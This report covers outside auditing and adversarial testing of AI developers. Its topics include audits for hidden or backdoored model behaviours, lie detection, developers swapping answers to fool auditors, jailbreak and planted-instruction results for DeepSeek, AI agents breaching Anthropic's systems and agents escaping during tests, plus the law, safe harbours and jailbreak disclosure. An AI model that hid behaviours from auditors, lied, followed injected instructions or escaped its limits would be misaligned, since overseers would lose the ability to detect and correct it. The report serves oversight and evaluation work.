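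This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but one unsuccessful team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, and the training data's value may be considerable. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits rarely detected a model's planted loyalty to a politician, and never did so unless the auditors knew which politician it favoured, while a check of the training data picked out planted examples.

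Even a tester with access to the training data can still miss an adversarial model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an auditing agent that could read a model's fine-tuning data and query the model before and after fine-tuning. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of its audits of harmless models, the agent raised an alarm in only 56.2% of its audits of eight adversarial models.

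In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) obtained results that look much better for black-box testing. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

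With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. The five tools that read or altered the target's internal state did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confessing.

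The agent caused part of the trouble by using its tools badly. For example, one tool nudged models towards honesty but often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might benefit more from white-box access.

"Black-box" access here also includes more than the public usually gets. The three best tools made the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or finish a reply that someone else had begun, which ordinary chat windows don't allow. For example, some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When these models had to write the user's messages, the users they wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts, whereas none of the white-box tools helped.

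Even when access to the weights seems to help a tester, the benefit may come from being able to calculate. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) separates the two. AI auditors examined small networks that predict patients' medical risks, using the weights alone, the weights with a calculator, or only the networks' predictions with a calculator. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, GPT-6 Astra with a calculator found planted relationships as well from the predictions as from the weights. But a tester can vary a small network's few inputs one at a time, and can't do that with everything a person might type into a chatbot.

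### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published three simulated audits that varied access, queries and computing power together. In each, a small neural network called a probe served as the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers, then scored it on new ones.

The probe's access increased in steps. At first, it received only the model's answer. It then received the numerical score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of the word probabilities. Finally, it gained access to the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting near the output and working back. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe.

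For unfairness, the measure was the average error in the probe's estimate. For the other two tasks, it was the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
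| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then barely at all |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries, mainly with more access | Score rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
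| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

Unfairness here means the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups. This is a fact about outputs, so outputs are enough to measure it, and the main obstacle is chance. Suppose a lender's model approves about half the applicants in each group, and a tester sends it n invented applications, half from each. The standard error of the gap she measures, which is its typical error through chance, is

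√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n.

With 4 applications, the standard error is 0.5, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. It falls to 0.1 with 100 applications and to 0.01, or one percentage point, with 10,000. An outsider who submits enough applications can therefore measure this kind of unfairness precisely, provided the developer answers honestly.

Access to a model's internals may still help if the tester is concerned with more than the gap in a particular set of outputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a concept inside the model instead of rewording the input. The method often indicated substantial bias where a test of inputs and outputs showed little.

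The lie detectors worked on replies from language models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Their average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access to only the layer nearest the output would therefore have given the auditor most of the benefit, except on Mistral, where deeper layers also helped. Results without inside access also varied by model, and detectors that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

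The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models' internal states may partly reflect the instruction to lie, so a probe may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. A model that deceived people for its own reasons would have no such instruction.

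### When the developer swaps the answers

An auditor who relies on outputs has to trust that they are the model's real answers to her questions. In the second of these audits, the developer cheats by running the model on a different input and reporting that response.

Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 100 applications from men and 100 from women. The model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. For 20 of the rejected women, the developer finds a similar applicant whom the model would approve and reports that applicant's result instead. The auditor counts 60 approvals in each group and concludes that the model treats them equally. Sending more applications would make her more confident in the wrong figure.

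No single answer looks odd, because "approve" is an ordinary output. To spot the swap, the tester would already need to know how the model treats that applicant, which is what she is trying to find out. This is why the probes given only answers stayed at 0.50, however many queries they had.

Seeing the score behind each answer helps a tester mainly when the developer is careless. Say the model gives the rejected woman −1.5, where anything above zero means approval. If the developer substitutes her nearest approved neighbour, that person's score will often be close to zero, and a run of such scores looks suspicious. When Goyal and colleagues tried this simple swap as a comparison, the score alone was enough for nearly perfect detection. In their main experiment, the developer instead picked a neighbour whose score was about as far above zero as the original's was below it, which for this woman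 would be near +1.5. Seeing the score then raised detection by only 0.08 on average.

The hidden layer closest to the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details that later layers discard. For example, one unit in this layer might add an applicant's income and savings, in thousands of dollars. If the auditor submits an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5, the unit should give 35. If the developer returns 44, and the auditor has worked out from other queries what the unit does, the auditor can tell that the result came from a different applicant.

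None of the steps in this experiment gave the tester the model's weights. A tester with a copy of the model could run the application through it herself and compare the results, though she would still need to know that her copy was the model customers use. If the product is open to the public, an uninvited tester can send the same application from an ordinary account, and a developer that doesn't recognise her as an auditor won't know which answers to change.

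Goyal and colleagues could score all three audits because they knew the answers, which a real auditor wouldn't. They trained the unfairness probes using 1,155 models whose gaps they had already measured, whereas a real auditor may have only one model, with an unknown gap. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters. The probes also couldn't adapt each question to the previous answer, as a good human tester would. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The numbers probably won't apply to a real audit of a leading model, but the explanations for why access matters more in some tasks are more likely to.

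### Grading access and confidence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but doesn't say exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- Access Level 1 is black-box, but more generous than what a customer gets. Testers can use versions of the model without safety training, read its reasoning and switch off its filters.
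- Access Level 2 adds grey-box tools, such as word probabilities, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.
- Access Level 3 adds the model's full internal computations, along with detailed records of its training data and of the developer's own tests.

They think leading developers could already offer Level 2. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

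Every level allows at least 20 business days, which the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Extra access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one aspect of access can replace another, since a backdoor can be very hard to find without inside access, even with the full training data. The simulated audits suggest that whether it can depends on the task. Extra queries substituted well for inside access in measuring unfairness, but were useless for exposing swapped answers when they were the probe's only input.

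Even a tester with complete access to one model can't tell from it whether the company is safe. The tester may examine the company's safest product while a riskier model runs internally, or approve a well-guarded public interface while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits of whole companies by how much confidence the audits justify, on a scale they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough.

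| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
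| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

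Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value, so a developer that swapped its answers would probably not be caught. At AAL-2, she checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. At AAL-3, she can examine any system or decision, which some embedded evaluators cannot do. Transluce, for example, has to ask OpenAI for any extra access. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with a company that deliberately deceives its auditors, which an adverse tester would treat as possible from the start.

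### What companies fear, and what might reassure them

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, which are trade secrets. Outsiders with only ordinary access have extracted training data and used a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Training data and logs may also contain people's private information. Anyone who obtained leaked weights would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Evaluators who work with several developers might carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

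Some motives for limiting access are less respectable. Casper and colleagues point out that a deeper audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage a company's reputation and make it legally liable.

A developer can protect the weights by running analyses that testers write on its own servers. The testers can then use white-box methods without holding a copy of the model, and can practise on a mock version first. A clever tester could still reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of internal results, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. The arrangement also does little to stop a dishonest developer from doctoring the results.

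Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, are meant to keep the tester and the developer from seeing each other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also want test environments to prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

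Testers can also work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. A developer can add confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file a tester opens. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make an auditor about as safe as an employee. Employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

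Most of these safeguards rely on vetting and contracts. They suit an evaluator with a reputation to protect, but no developer would willingly let a rival's engineers or a plaintiff's expert into its secure room. Adverse testers therefore mostly have to work from outside, unless the developer has published the weights. If it has, anyone, including a rival company or government, can retrain the model or inspect its layers, and the developer can't revoke that access. Testers usually still won't have the training data.

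## Tests made without the company's consent

Someone a developer would not let into its secure room can still subscribe to its chatbot, download its model if the weights are public, or look for a way into its computers. Since 2023, a newspaper with a lawsuit, a group of broadcasters, a rival government and a security start-up have each examined leading AI companies in one of these ways and published a bad result. All four had something to gain from such a result.

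### The New York Times and ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, in December 2023 for training AI on its articles without permission. Its complaint included 100 examples of a model producing several paragraphs of Times journalism. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper typed in the first few words or sentences of an article and let the model continue.

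OpenAI replied the next month in a blog post that called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had "cherry-picked" examples from many attempts (Fortune, 2024). Its February motion to dismiss parts of the case was much harsher, alleging that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", using deceptive prompts, a bug and tens of thousands of attempts (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). But OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024). The Times's lawyer answered that the supposed hacking was simply use of OpenAI's products.

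The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Suppose a model reproduces an article once in every 5,000 tries. A tester who tries 20,000 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one copy. That copy is good evidence that the model has memorised the article, because a model would not produce several paragraphs of the Times by chance. Without the number of failures, though, it is almost no help in estimating how often ordinary users get articles this way.

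The lawsuit eventually produced better evidence of how often verbatim copying occurs, because a court can make a company open its records to an opponent. Judge Sidney Stein let the case go ahead in March 2025, and late that year a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises what OpenAI told the court in October 2026. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

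If that count is correct, OpenAI was justified in calling the behaviour rare, and the Times was justified in saying that the model could do it. Which matters more depends on the legal question. A rate of one in 830,000 makes it hard to argue that readers use ChatGPT to copy out articles instead of subscribing. But the news publishers' own motion now concerns only training, and they object to the copying of articles to train the model, whether or not it reproduces much of them. They also object to the use of articles to ground a chatbot's answers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Such answers can compete with a newspaper without repeating its sentences.

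In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The US government had already sided with OpenAI (AFP, 2026, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*). Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By mid-November he had not ruled, and the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

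### Public broadcasters and AI assistants

News organisations can also test AI systems without suing the developers. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a study of how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, most of them European. The full report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes the method in detail.

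The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages altogether. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The issues they counted as significant included inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader.

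| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The widely reported figure of 45% is easy to misread. It depends heavily on Gemini, and the average for the other three assistants is about 34%. It also includes answers that gave no sources or cited a page that did not support them, even if what they told the user was true. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers. That is still a poor record for a source of news, but The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* has a stronger headline than the data justify.

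The broadcasters have an obvious interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The report uses the findings to argue for more control over how assistants use publishers' work, more prominent links and possible regulation. Their own employees judged the answers. However, the organisers say this was "not adversarial testing", because they did not pick questions to force mistakes or take difficulty into account. Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, which should have removed some unfair marks. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants off their sites.

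The wording of the questions may have made the assistants look worse. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which people seldom type. An assistant following that instruction may credit a broadcaster with something it never reported. The instruction suited the organisers, who wanted to see how assistants handled their material, but it makes the sourcing figures a less reliable guide to everyday use.

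Nobody rated search engine results or journalists' answers on the same scale. The only earlier figures for comparison were the BBC's. The share of answers it rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

Reuters asked the companies for comment when the study came out. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by then, and the models have changed since. But the EBU was still quoting the study's figures at a UN event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

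Two newer tests by other organisations are more favourable to chatbots. NPR, the American broadcaster, took part in the EBU's study, and in 2026 it worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to ask six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots a fixed set of questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and none repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive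 questions, but some presented old information as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

Both of these used different questions and scoring from the EBU's study, so neither repeats it. They still suggest that its findings about outdated and badly sourced answers were real, and that 45% is a bad estimate of how often a current chatbot misleads people.

### The US government and DeepSeek

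American officials have been open about what they hope to find in Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate them. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has since compared Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid to remove from American networks. Its first group of recommendations is for building an American alternative.

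NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

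The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to sampling error, but it concerns one attack, and American developers may have prepared for that one in particular. DeepSeek had partly conceded this weakness in its *Nature* paper on R1 that September, where it rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that a separate risk-control system raised it to a high standard. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that system, so CAISI's result is most relevant to people who run DeepSeek themselves.

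CAISI's claim about price was weaker. Its headline finding that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones was based on one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. A buyer who looked at other American models could have reached a different conclusion.

CAISI's (2026) study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, is more careful. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those DeepSeek did well on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. This check matters when the developer isn't helping, because a tester who chooses the wrong settings will get a poor score that doesn't reflect the model's ability.

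To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then rescaled ability so that every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task DeepSeek solves 50% of the time, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. The lag was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report.

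Most of the difference comes from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. DeepSeek scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, 44% to 78% on translating programs between programming languages, and 32% to 71% on hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of tasks. On the other six, DeepSeek was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. The puzzles and translation exercises aren't public, so no developer can have trained on the answers, but DeepSeek also can't check its scores on them.

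CAISI did publish one result that American companies won't have liked. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs. A tester hostile to DeepSeek would gain nothing by inventing this result, so it is some evidence that the staff reported what they found.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models, which the testers did not name (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 41 tasks it never achieved a full exploit, while the American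 models managed 20 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Because the American models are unnamed, nobody outside the two institutes can repeat the comparison.

METR tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025, also without the companies' involvement. It sells no competing product and has no instruction to show that America is ahead, though some of the companies' American competitors give it free use of their models. In what it called a preliminary evaluation, METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could do about as much on their own as leading models from late 2024, a lag of six to nine months. METR used different tasks and earlier models, so its result can't confirm CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro, but the similarity makes that estimate harder to dismiss as propaganda.

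### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up, tested Anthropic's business systems instead of its models. In October 2026 its researchers announced that their AI agents had entered those systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) describes the announcement and the argument that followed.

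Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

No one disputes that Cathedral got in, because Anthropic, which had the most reason to deny it, has admitted it. How much the break-in matters is harder to judge. Losing a salary list is embarrassing but far less serious than losing the weights of a leading model, which Anthropic says did not happen. But internal messages can help an attacker impersonate colleagues and gain further access. Cathedral gets more publicity if people think the break-in was serious, while Anthropic benefits if they think it was minor. Outsiders can't inspect the systems involved,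 so readers have little reason to believe either side's assessment of the danger without a third party's.

The argument about the rules also matters legally. A bug bounty gives hackers permission to attack certain systems in certain ways. If Cathedral went beyond those limits, it entered a company's computers without permission, and a court may give less weight to its good intentions.

### How to judge a hostile finding

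A tester's motive is a reason to check a finding. The table applies four especially useful kinds of check to the cases above.

| Case | Can outsiders repeat it? | How did the tester choose the sample? | What is the comparison? | Who else has checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | In principle, with the openings of articles | By success | None for how often it happens | OpenAI's expert, on frequency |
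| Broadcasters | Partly; the products have changed | From popular searches | Each other and an earlier BBC study | Full Fact and NPR, with other questions |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | On public benchmarks only | In advance | Leading American models | METR, on earlier models |
| Cathedral | No | One target | None | Anthropic, which confirms the entry |

Publishing the prompts lets other people try them, but if they can't reproduce a result, the developer may simply have fixed the problem. Testers of a commercial chatbot should therefore keep dated copies of its answers, as the broadcasters did. Such fixes are less of a problem with open models, because a file downloaded in April will behave the same way in December. DeepSeek could not, for example, quietly repair V4 Pro and then deny CAISI's findings.

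How the tester chose the sample matters most when she reports a rate, because a percentage means little if she picked the cases after seeing the answers. Comparisons are easy to leave out and can reverse the impression a number gives. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood in one answer out of ten sounds bad, but the search engine it might replace may return falsehoods more often.

Replication by someone without the same interest is the best of these checks, though a developer's own admission is nearly as good. Anthropic, for example, confirmed Cathedral's break-in though it had no wish to. OpenAI's count of 24 copies deserves more suspicion because it favours OpenAI. Its strongest support is OpenAI's statement that the publishers' experts found much the same. If the publishers don't contest that statement, the argument about frequency is probably over.

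### What the law allows

Most developers' terms of service forbid some of what testers do, such as bypassing safeguards or extracting data, so a tester could lose her account and, in theory, be sued for breach of contract. OpenAI, for example, complained that The New York Times had violated its terms by using deceptive prompts.

Anti-hacking law is more frightening because it carries prison sentences. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules counted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into the database even though he misused it. Under that ruling, a person exceeds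 authorised access by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

A journalist who types odd questions into a chatbot through an ordinary account is therefore probably safe from this statute, even if this breaks the terms of service. Cathedral is in a weaker position, because salary records and internal messages are plainly off limits to the public. Its best defence would be that the bug bounty gave it permission, which Anthropic disputes.

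The Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It also applies only to security research, which may not include testing for racial bias or bad medical advice.

American copyright law creates a further risk because it forbids breaking digital locks on protected works. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on AI's trustworthiness, and the government refused in October 2024. It did not dispute that the research was useful, but thought the researchers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which a copyright exemption would not remove.

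### Safe harbour

The best-known proposal for removing those obstacles is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues. They asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and a technical one would protect those people from losing their accounts. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions looks just like a criminal who does. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that companies could at least offer a proper appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

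Companies have offered part of the proposed protection. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its existing promise to security researchers so that it also covers research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise for AI testing that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it treat good-faith tests as authorised and agree not to sue.

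Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring a model after release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's disclosure rules. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The promise covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it does little for people who test a model without asking.

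Legislators have mostly focused on conventional hacking. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws, report them promptly and take only what they need. The protection excludes anyone who seeks an economic benefit beyond normal pay for the work, which would rule out an investor like the one that bet against St Jude Medical. Protections for people who act in good faith suit adverse testers poorly, because the people with the least at stake can claim them most easily. A newspaper that is suing a developer, or an engineer at a rival company, would be unwise to rely on them.

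### Tests a company cannot refuse

A regulator with legal powers doesn't need a safe harbour. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, or to judge whether a company complies when the documents the company has supplied aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other means, including its source code. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), a company that breaks the rules could lose access to the European market and be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

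The Commission may soon find out how far these powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after authorised tests of their agents had reached real systems. Some lawyers think the companies have a good defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests.

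That argument is strongest for a model nobody could buy, such as the research model in OpenAI's incident, but it has two weaknesses. First, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, although that exclusion seems meant for deliberate trials, and nobody meant these agents to reach Hugging Face. Second, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from their development, as well as from their sale and use. It would be odd to impose that duty and then exempt development. But a broad reading of the Act could make companies answerable to the EU for every experiment they run, which the exemption was presumably meant to prevent.

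The United States has no comparable federal power. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced AI join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could be fined at least $1 million for each day of unauthorised deployment. Illinois has already passed its requirement for yearly audits, but developers will presumably choose their own qualified auditors, as companies do with accountants.

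Dario Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block training runs it considered too risky. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis, because a company that already hosts evaluators would find such a law easier to obey than a newer competitor would. But Anthropic could no longer decline a test, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute wanted to examine Mythos 5.1, or end the arrangement if the results were unwelcome.

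## How findings lead to repairs

A company can receive an accurate warning and still mishandle it, as St Jude Medical did. Before a finding makes anyone safer, a tester has to report it, and the developer has to reproduce it, rate its severity, assign it to a team and repair it. Someone should then test the repair and tell the public. The developer controls most of these steps.

### From report to repair

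A customer who discovers that the bank's assistant sometimes reveals other people's balances first has to find someone to tell. Banks usually have a security team that takes such reports, but many AI developers have no equivalent for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a definite route for reporting them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

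In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The email included screenshots of xAI's model explaining how to build a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have been disorganised, but legal scholars have pointed out a worse possibility, that a developer may prefer to have no record of a flaw because plaintiffs could later use the record to prove negligence.

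Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give the sender no acknowledgement and no way to describe a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the repairs take so long. Even if Google is right, people still need somewhere to send a report, and slow repairs are only a reason to allow more time.

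The company's engineers next try to reproduce the failure. If the bank's assistant leaks a balance in one attempt out of 50, an engineer who tries ten times has an 82% chance of not seeing the leak, and may close the report. A full transcript and the exact version of the system make this mistake less likely. For this reason, OpenAI asks the firms that attack its models to submit records of their attacks.

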